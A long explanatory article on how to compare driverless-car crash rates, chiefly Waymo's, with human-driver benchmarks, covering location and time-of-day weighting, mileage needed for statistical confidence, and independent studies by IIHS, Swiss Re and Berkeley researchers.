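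Jang compared how often cars struck and were struck in the more serious rear-end crashes. Human-driven cars do both equally often, but driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Driverless cars were also no more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary at impact, which Jang takes as a sign that abrupt braking did not distort the result. But a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it, so this does not rule out phantom braking.

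An automated car that is struck from behind may still have contributed to the crash. Among the rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, the automated car was the striking vehicle in about 6% but probably the main contributor in 13%. They based these judgements on accounts written by the companies, which may understate the cars' role. In Jang's study, a language model that read only the companies' accounts identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed this. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they also rely on the companies' accounts.

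Insurance claims are one way to measure responsibility without reading such accounts. When an insurer pays for harm to somebody else, it has usually accepted that its customer was liable. Di Lillo and colleagues (2023), working with Waymo, found that over 3.8 million miles, driverless cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims of this kind than human drivers, and no injury claims.

A car can drive poorly without being legally responsible for a crash. Cummings describes automated cars that detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway but did not slow down or sound the horn, and others that hit the doors of people getting out of parked cars. A court might blame the other person in each case, but an experienced city driver expects such mistakes and often avoids the crash.

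## Which miles are compared, and how many are enough

Comparing crash rates takes as much care in choosing the miles as in counting the crashes. A mile through a nightlife district at 2 a.m. is far more dangerous than a mile on a quiet street on a Tuesday morning, and driverless taxis drive a different mix of the two than the general public does. A fleet also has to drive enough miles that a good record is unlikely to be luck.

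### Why a national average misleads

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* summarises a study of fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average therefore overstates the rate in Boston, and understates it in Memphis, by a factor of about three.

If Boston's rate is 1, the national average is about 3 and the Memphis rate is 8.4. A fleet in Boston with a rate of 1.5 would be half as dangerous as the national average, but 50% more dangerous than Boston's own drivers. A fleet in Memphis with a rate of 4.2 would be 40% more dangerous than the national average, but half as dangerous as Memphis's own drivers.

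Across the 50 areas, ordinary streets had 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways, so a benchmark that covers all roads is unfair to a taxi fleet that stays off freeways.

### Weighting the human rate by where the fleet drives

A city average can mislead in the same way, because streets within a city differ. The remedy is to work out the human crash rate in each area, multiply it by the share of the fleet's miles in that area, and add up the results:

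adjusted benchmark = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *w* is an area's share of the fleet's miles and *r* is the human crash rate there. The result is the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove in the same places as the fleet.

Suppose a second company starts a service in the invented city, where residents have 2.7 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Residents' miles (millions) | Residents' crashed vehicles | Residents' rate | Second fleet's miles (millions) | Second fleet's crashed cars | Second fleet's rate |
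|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 500 | 3,600 | 7.2 | 2 | 16 | 8.0 |
| Suburbs | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1.2 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |
| Whole city | 2,000 | 5,400 | 2.7 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

In each area, the second fleet's cars have 11% more injury crashes than residents do. The fleet's overall rate is still 26% below the city average, because it does 90% of its driving in the suburbs, where residents do 75% of theirs. Weighting the residents' rates by the fleet's share of driving in each area gives an adjusted benchmark of 0.1 × 7.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.8, and the fleet's rate of 2.0 is 11% above it.

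The adjustment can also help a fleet. If the city's first driverless fleet, which has a rate of 1.35, does half its driving downtown, its adjusted benchmark is 4.2 and its reduction grows from 50% to 68%.

In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Waymo, their employer. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each cell from police records and government traffic counts. They then weighted each cell by its share of the 21.9 million driverless miles Waymo's cars had driven up to June 2024. The table shows how many times higher this made the human benchmark.

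| Crashes counted | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the adjustments favour Waymo, because its customers tend to travel through busy commercial districts where human drivers crash more. The figures for deaths are too uncertain to show a difference in any of the three places. Such adjustments could determine whether a mediocre fleet appears safer than human drivers. A fleet whose rate of police-reported crashes was 20% above the San Francisco average would be 13% below the adjusted benchmark.

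The adjustment did not always favour Waymo. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with a relatively low crash rate, and the multiplier was below 1. In Arizona, its older minivans drove all of their 909,000 miles in suburban Chandler, where the multiplier was 1.01. A company that starts in areas with low crash rates therefore looks safer than it should against a city-wide average, and may lose that advantage as its service spreads.

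The cells are coarse enough that one can contain both a main road and a quiet side street, and the traffic counts lack detail for local roads. Chen and colleagues expect coarse cells to make the adjustment too small. Waymo now adjusts its published benchmark for location and releases the mileage for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The injury benchmark of 3.77 used for Waymo's headline result is also an average weighted by the fleet's miles in each metropolitan area. The San Francisco area accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because the human rate there is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo moved more of its driving to Phoenix, its overall percentage reduction would probably shrink even if its cars drove just as well.

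### Driving at night

Waymo's published benchmark is not adjusted for time of day, because the traffic counts behind it are annual averages. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adjusting for it in San Francisco, using 2016 traffic estimates. Waymo's cars did 40.5% of their driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Matching the human benchmark to Waymo's driving hours raised it by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment.

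*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used more detailed traffic data from the company Inrix. It covered the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., when they were 2.00 to 4.82 times the average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times the average at weekends, depending on the type of crash. Those hours account for 1.5% of human driving but, according to Waymo, about four times that share of its fleet's driving.

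People driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human crash rate. Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

The adjustment of 1.41 to 1.71 covers location as well as time, so it should not be applied on top of the published benchmark, which already includes location. With both adjustments removed, Waymo would still have 69% to 75% fewer injury crashes.

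Matching the hours also changes which human drivers are in the benchmark, because drunk drivers are more common at night. The multiplier of 1.41 to 1.71 therefore reflects both harder conditions, such as darkness, and worse drivers.

### Differences that remain

Several other differences between the fleet's driving and the public's remain.

| Difference | Why it remains | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
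| Severe weather | Waymo suspends driving in the heaviest rain, fog and blowing sand, while some people keep driving | Favours Waymo slightly |
| Snow | Neither record contains much | Little effect in the present five areas, but no evidence about snowy cities |
| Vehicle age | Waymo's cars are newer than the average car | Favours Waymo |
| Freeways | Waymo's benchmark excludes them | Fair for ordinary streets, but misleading if applied to all roads |
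| Date | The human data in the two studies are from 2022 and 2023, while Waymo's driving continued into 2024 and 2025 | Could favour either side |

Chen and colleagues think the weather matters little, because conditions bad enough to stop the service are rare in these cities. They could not adjust for it, since nobody records how far people drive in such weather.

The evidence on vehicle age is better. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. Compared with models from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Newer vehicles are a harder standard, but vehicle age explains very little of Waymo's advantage in claims.

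### How many miles without a death

Even a comparison of perfectly matched miles is weak evidence if there are too few of them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

The usual tool is the Poisson model, which gives the probability of different numbers of rare events. It assumes that the average rate is constant and that crashes are independent, so one crash does not make another more likely. If λ is the death rate per mile and *m* is the number of miles, the expected number of deaths is λ*m*. The probability of exactly *k* deaths is

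P(*k*) = (λ*m*)ᵏ e^(−λ*m*) ÷ *k*!

The probability of no deaths is therefore e^(−λ*m*).

Suppose the driverless cars are really as dangerous as human drivers. They might still go a long way without killing anyone, but the luck required grows with the distance. At the conventional standard of 95% confidence, such luck should have no more than a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λ*m*) = 0.05, so λ*m* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *m* ≈ 3 ÷ λ

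The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock get the same answer from a slightly different formula, which treats each mile as a separate trial.

By the same reasoning, the required mileage rises with each death, to about 435 million miles for a fleet with one death and about 580 million for a fleet with two.

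Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. But the 275 million figure assumes a record without deaths, so it does not apply to Waymo, whose cars have been in fatal crashes.

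### Common crashes and large differences

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers usually takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances needed to show this for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher than this, with no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
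| Miles to measure a similar rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from this formula:

*m* = λₐ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λₕ − λₐ))²

Here λₕ is the human rate and λₐ is the driverless cars' true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, a smaller gap requires many more miles. Showing a 5% lower death rate would take 215 billion miles.

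A large improvement takes far fewer miles to show. The formula is unreliable when only a few deaths are expected, but a direct calculation with the Poisson model gives about 1.8 billion miles for cars that prevent half of deaths and about 580 million for cars that prevent 80%. The estimate of more than 10 billion miles that Waymo's researchers cited in the Chandler study is therefore too high for a car that is much safer than human drivers.

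Waymo's cars were driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). At that pace, it would take just over three years to drive 580 million miles and about 61 years to drive 11 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation. Schneier cited the report for this conclusion as recently as December 2025. The conclusion still holds for testing a car before its release and for showing small improvements in the death rate. But Waymo has now driven well over the 161 million miles needed to show a 20% reduction in injuries, and its measured reduction is far larger.

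Almost all the uncertainty in comparing human and driverless crash rates comes from the smaller driverless record, because human crash rates are already known precisely. Hundreds of millions of driverless miles are therefore not negligible, despite the common objection that Americans drive trillions of miles each year. Waymo, for example, had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million driverless miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. In that comparison, enlarging the human record beyond 100 million miles hardly changes the margin of error.

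More miles reduce only the uncertainty due to luck. The second fleet in the invented city had 40 cars in injury crashes, where the city average predicts 54. Luck alone would produce a count that low only about 3% of the time, so the company could call its 26% reduction statistically significant. But the fleet's rate was 11% higher than that of residents on the same streets. Another 100 million miles in the suburbs would make the 26% reduction look more certain without correcting the comparison.

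By contrast, the 11% excess could easily be due to chance. The adjusted benchmark predicts 36 crashed cars, and a fleet exactly as safe as residents would have 40 or more about a quarter of the time. IIHS found a similarly uncertain result in Austin, where Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% above the human rate in a relatively small sample.

### When crashes are not independent

Assuming that crashes are independent is reasonable for human drivers, since one person's crash in Phoenix seldom affects another's in Tucson. The assumption is weaker for driverless cars that share software. In April 2026, Apollo Go's taxis appeared to shut down across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted.

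A crash record is less informative when several crashes share a fault. In the invented city, the first fleet had 27 cars in injury crashes. If these crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same distance is 18 to 39. If they came in threes, from nine separate faults, the interval widens to between 12 and 51, and its upper end is close to the 54 expected of residents.

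The problem is worse for deaths. A fleet could drive 275 million miles without killing anyone and still have a fault that will one day cause several deaths at once. The Poisson calculation would not reveal this fault, because it treats future deaths as separate events that occur at the same average rate.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

News coverage and crash reports identify at least three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The earliest was in San Francisco in January 2025. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a Level 4 car with nobody aboard.

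The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:20 a.m. on 14 September 2025. According to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo car was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) adds that the Waymo was empty, and that another car ran over the rider less than a second later and then drove off.

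In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

In Tempe and Dallas, another road user began the sequence of events, but the crashes still count, because the human benchmark also ignores fault.

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million measured miles. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. This is a rough standard, because it covers all American roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Even with a perfect benchmark, we could learn very little from two events. They are compatible with a long-run average of 0.2 to 7.2 events over that distance, so Waymo's rate could be more than 90% below that standard or more than twice as high.

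Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not yet compare them separately. It has already published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to add the comparison later. Until then, it counts deaths in the category "serious injury or worse". The published figures imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Even allowing for chance, a long-run average above nine would be unlikely, so the reduction is at least 84% at 95% confidence.

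Combining deaths with serious injuries is sensible, because a count of serious injuries alone would make a car look safe if its crashes killed people instead of injuring them. But the combined figure can hide an increase in deaths. Suppose human drivers would have had 58 severe crashes, six of them fatal, and a driverless fleet has 22, of which 12 are fatal. The fleet has 62% fewer severe crashes but twice as many fatal ones. Nothing suggests this has happened with Waymo's cars, but the combined rate could not rule it out.

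Waymo also argues that its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving, but that does not make up for the missing miles.

### From five areas to a sixth

The weighting formula can also predict a fleet's crash rate in a new place. For this, it uses the fleet's own rate in each kind of condition instead of the human rate, weighted by how much the fleet will drive in that condition.

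Suppose that the first fleet in the invented city drove 10 million miles downtown and 10 million in the suburbs, and that 21 of its 27 crashed cars were downtown. Its rates are then 2.1 crashed cars per million miles downtown and 0.6 in the suburbs. For a new city where 90% of its driving would be suburban, the formula predicts an overall rate of 0.1 × 2.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.75, compared with 1.35 in the first city, even though the software is the same.

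In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model of this kind. Their simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second and whether it has to brake for a hazard. Each hazardous state has its own accident risk, so the car's overall safety depends on how long it spends in each state, even within one operational design domain.

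Such predictions require a crash rate for every condition. If a fifth of the driving in the new city is in snow, and the fleet has never driven in snow, the formula is missing a rate. Suppose the fleet's rate is 1.35 in all other conditions and the new city's residents average 2.7. The fleet would remain safer overall as long as its rate in snow stayed below 8.1, six times its usual rate, but no one can tell from its record whether it would.

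Waymo's record is more useful for a warm city with familiar roads. Its injury crash rates in the five measured areas range from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's highest rate is less than half the lowest human rate, so its cars are unlikely to be more dangerous than human drivers in a similar sixth city. The size of the reduction is harder to predict. If Waymo's rate stayed within its present range, the reduction would be 57% to 74% in a city with a human rate of 2, and 87% to 92% in one with a rate of 6.5.

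Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its published analysis in the June 2026 data and stressed how consistent its results had been as the service expanded. The figures imply about seven injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, compared with about 55 expected of human drivers. Although the test is small, this is good evidence that Waymo's earlier record transferred to one more city.

A steady overall average is weaker evidence, because a small new service barely changes it. If Waymo added 5 million miles in a city where its cars crashed at the average human benchmark rate of 3.77, its overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

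Waymo also chooses where and when to expand, so its five areas are not a random sample of American cities. It presumably starts where it expects its cars to do well, and other cities may be harder to drive in.

### How insurers might price a new city

Insurers need a figure for a new city before anyone has driven there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapted a standard insurance method to this problem. The basic version combines a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities:

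estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

*Z* is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as evidence from the city accumulates. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, from June 2025 to April 2026, and an estimated 116 million miles.

| City | Crashes per million miles | Weight on its own record (*Z*) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
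| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even Phoenix, with an estimated 47 million miles, has a weight below one half, so an insurer using this method relies less on the city's own record than on the average across cities.

Austin's rate is probably too high. Jang estimated each city's miles from that city's share of Waymo's total up to December 2025. Austin's total nearly doubled in the following six months, so its share of the recent driving was larger than Jang assumed.

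Jang then tried to predict crash rates in Miami, Boston and Denver by measuring how closely each one resembled the four cities in roads, population and past crashes. Boston was most like San Francisco, and Denver was most like Austin. The predictions were so uncertain that, at 95% confidence, the highest plausible rate was about 19 times the lowest for Denver, 58 times for Boston and 250 times for Miami.

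The middle estimates for the new cities, between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, are not evidence that Waymo's cars would crash less often there than in the four cities, where the average was 5.59. Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes.

Jang also tested the method by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Using one average rate for every city gave very poor predictions, and allowing rates to differ between cities gave much better ones. Also accounting for how similar the cities were did not improve the predictions further. Simulations suggested that about 12 cities would be needed to reliably detect a benefit from including similarity, even if Jang's measure of it were correct.

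Denver is no longer a hypothetical case, because Waymos now drive there. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that a human driver ran into the back of one in August. One crash is not enough to estimate a crash rate, but mileage and crash data from Denver would soon provide a better estimate than any prediction based on Phoenix or Austin.

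### Freeways and new software

Comparing miles from similar cities does not account for the differences between freeways and streets. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. Understanding AI reports that the car stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it, but after more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass the car hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

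Stopping is often cautious on a city street but can be very dangerous on a freeway. Even if Waymo's comparison covered freeways, it would not include the crash, because nothing touched the Waymo.

Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on ordinary streets, so a fleet would need about 2.3 times as many freeway miles to show the same percentage reduction in fatal crashes.

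New software raises the same problem, because results from earlier versions may not apply to it. For common crashes, a new release can be checked quickly. Dividing 3 by the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles gives about 800,000 miles. If a release drove that far without an injury crash, that would show at 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo's fleet covered that distance in less than two days in late 2025.

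A software release with Waymo's usual injury rate would pass this test only about 59% of the time, so a failure would often mean only that more driving was needed. The same test for deaths would take about 18 months at that pace, and by then the company would probably have replaced the software.

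## What the records of deployed fleets show

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for researchers to measure how often the cars are in injury crashes. Researchers have used police records, insurance claims and federal crash reports to compare the cars with human drivers. No other operator's record allows as good a measurement, but a small study in San Francisco shows how much operators can differ.

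### Waymo's own count

Waymo released its latest figures on 24 September 2026, and they were still the newest in late November. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles on ordinary streets up to the end of June. For each outcome, Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided. The expected and actual counts follow from these:

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
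|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

About 330 of the 1,024 expected injury crashes come from adjusting for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would have an estimated 513 fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 841.

The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. The table omits a few small groups.

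| Injury crashes by type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
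| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the expected injury crashes but 48% of the ones Waymo's cars had. Human drivers hit another vehicle from behind as often as they are hit, so a car that never ran into another vehicle but was hit as often as they are would show a 50% reduction in these crashes. Waymo's 48% is close to that. Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller sample, in which Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, though that figure comes from only two crashes.

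The results have changed little as the fleet has grown. After 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% while the mileage grew by 60%, so the cars must have done about as well over the added miles as before.

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). They sorted the crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types and compared each type with a benchmark based on police reports and state mileage figures. According to Jang, they found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly rarer. Both results have held up over another 215 million miles, which makes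 them more convincing because the researchers had chosen the crash types before the cars drove those miles.

The paper passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Reviewers judge whether a method is sound and whether the conclusions follow from the results, but they do not normally count the crashes again. Outsiders who repeat Waymo's calculations also have to trust the mileage the company reports.

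### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, worked with Waymo on the study of insurance claims mentioned earlier. The reductions of 88% in property-damage claims and 92% in injury claims are based on small numbers of Waymo claims. Human Progress lists the claims from Waymo's 25.3 million driverless miles alongside those expected of human drivers. Waymo had two injury claims, both still open. The human figures come from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

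| | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Expected of all human-driven cars | 78 | 26 |
| Expected of 2018–2021 models | About 64 | About 20 |

The last row follows from the 86% and 90% reductions that Waymo (2024) reported relative to newer cars. It implies that newer cars have about a fifth fewer claims than the average car, a much smaller improvement than Waymo's. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's two injury claims suggest a long-run rate at least 64% below that of the newer cars. But those models were already several years old when the study came out, so the study did not compare Waymo with a new car that had the latest safety systems, which is the standard Koopman proposes.

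Claims depend on liability, so few arise when somebody runs into the back of a Waymo. This may be why the reductions in claims are larger than the reduction in injury crashes.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, criticised an earlier Swiss Re study of Waymo for using possibly inaccurate estimates of how far insured people drive. Any such weakness in the larger study probably matters little, because people would have to drive more than eight times as far as Swiss Re assumed for their rate of property-damage claims to be as low as Waymo's.

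### How IIHS arrived at 64 crashes

For IIHS, Teoh and colleagues counted Waymo's crashes themselves, starting with the reports companies filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Reports filed by all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automated system on | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
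| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

Between the second and third stages, the researchers removed 239 incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. They removed two more because the companies' accounts were too incomplete to judge. They judged each remaining crash as if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any crash on which two did not.

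Waymo's cars had 372 driverless crashes among the 736, so the result depends heavily on this judgement:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 88% fewer |
| Clearly or possibly reportable, as IIHS counted them | 64 | 68% fewer |
| All | 372 | 83% more |

Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the IIHS researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they judged not reportable. Jang used a language model to apply a similar rule to the same kinds of crashes, and it classified 26.8% of them as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would reduce its advantage from 68% to 61%.

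The other check uses signs of police involvement in the federal reports. Teoh and colleagues found such signs in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They took this as evidence that their count was, if anything, too high. But the last group is much larger than the other two. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, and the reduction would be 59%. The estimated reduction of 68% could therefore be somewhat too high, but it would still be large.

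The results differ between cities:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

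Waymo had two crashes in Austin, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. The overall human crash rate also gives more weight to the areas where people drive most, which are not the areas where Waymo drove most. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's miles there changes the overall reduction in crashes only from 68% to 67%.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, based on 14 Waymo crashes. They excluded crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all such crashes count as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, the reduction is 75%.

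The Axios article *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its taxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". This is true for crashes with a serious injury or death, since human drivers would have had about 19 times as many. But they would have had only between five and six times as many injury crashes overall, and about three times as many of IIHS's police-reportable crashes.

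### Why IIHS and Waymo differ on San Francisco

The 35% reduction IIHS found in San Francisco is far smaller than the 90% in Waymo's figures, partly because the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes and the 90% covers injury crashes. In IIHS's data, Waymo had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and human drivers had 1.27, a reduction of 76%. Waymo's rate is based on only five crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 43% to 92% from chance alone.

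Waymo's 35% reduction is probably also too low because minor crashes are missing from California's police records. In IIHS's data, injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' crashes around San Francisco but only 41% in Austin, where the legal threshold for reporting damage is the same. If the share around San Francisco were also 41%, the human rate would be 3.1 instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would be 50%. The area's recorded mileage also rose by nearly 30% in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect that an error or a change in state reporting caused that year's sudden changes in mileage.

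The remaining gap, between 76% and 90% for injury crashes, comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's own injury rate is actually higher in its published figures, at 0.67 per million miles, than in IIHS's. Waymo counts any alleged injury, whereas IIHS generally left out crashes after which somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. The next table compares Waymo's 0.67 with four benchmarks for San Francisco:

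| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS: wider urban area, police records only | 1.27 | 47% |
| Waymo's 2023 study: city only, police records only | 3.9 | 83% |
| The same, with unreported crashes added | 5.8 | 88% |
| Waymo's current benchmark, also weighted by where its cars drive | 6.71 | 90% |

The largest difference is between the first and second rows, and the choice of area probably explains most of it. IIHS's area includes Oakland and other places around San Francisco, but Waymo's cars were then driving mostly within the city. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and explain that federal mileage data are easier to use for whole urban areas. Waymo's benchmark is better here because it matches the streets where the cars drove. The adjustment for unreported crashes is less certain, but removing it from the current benchmark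 still leaves an 85% reduction.

The periods differ too. IIHS's data end in 2024, after 16 million Waymo miles in the area, while Waymo's figures cover 82 million.

### Driverless taxis and Uber drivers

Chen and Shladover, of the University of California, Berkeley, compared driverless taxis with human drivers doing the same job in San Francisco. They took mileage and crash data from state and federal filings, excluding freeways. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, paid for the study.

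| Fleet | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a supervisor | 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 2022–2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 2022–2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 2022–2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

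Waymo's rate is slightly lower than Uber's, but the difference amounts to one or two crashes. Drivers may not have reported every crash to Uber, which would make its rate too low. However, Chen and Shladover counted every Uber crash in the city but only the miles of trips that began and ended there, which would make the rate too high. Ride-hailing drivers are also younger and work longer hours than the average motorist, so they don't represent the general public.

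The comparison between Waymo and Cruise is more informative, because both companies had to report even minor contacts. Cruise's combined rate was 4.3 times as high as Waymo's. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, although the two fleets may have driven at different times and on different streets. A city that had used Waymo's record to judge Cruise would have greatly underestimated Cruise's rate.

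Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, but the extra crashes were minor. Two of the 44 crashes caused an injury, and Uber drivers would have had about as many injury crashes over the same distance.

### How independent the evidence is

The researchers behind these comparisons differ in their independence from Waymo, but all of them used mileage that came from the operators.

| Comparison | Who made it | Source of driverless crashes | Source of human data |
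|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published figures | Waymo | Waymo's federal reports, plus police reports for serious injuries | Police records and state mileage |
| Insurance claims | Swiss Re and Waymo | Claims against Waymo | Swiss Re's claims data |
| Police-reportable crashes | IIHS | Companies' federal reports, which IIHS classified | Police records and federal mileage |
| San Francisco taxis | Berkeley researchers | State and federal filings | Uber's filings with the state |

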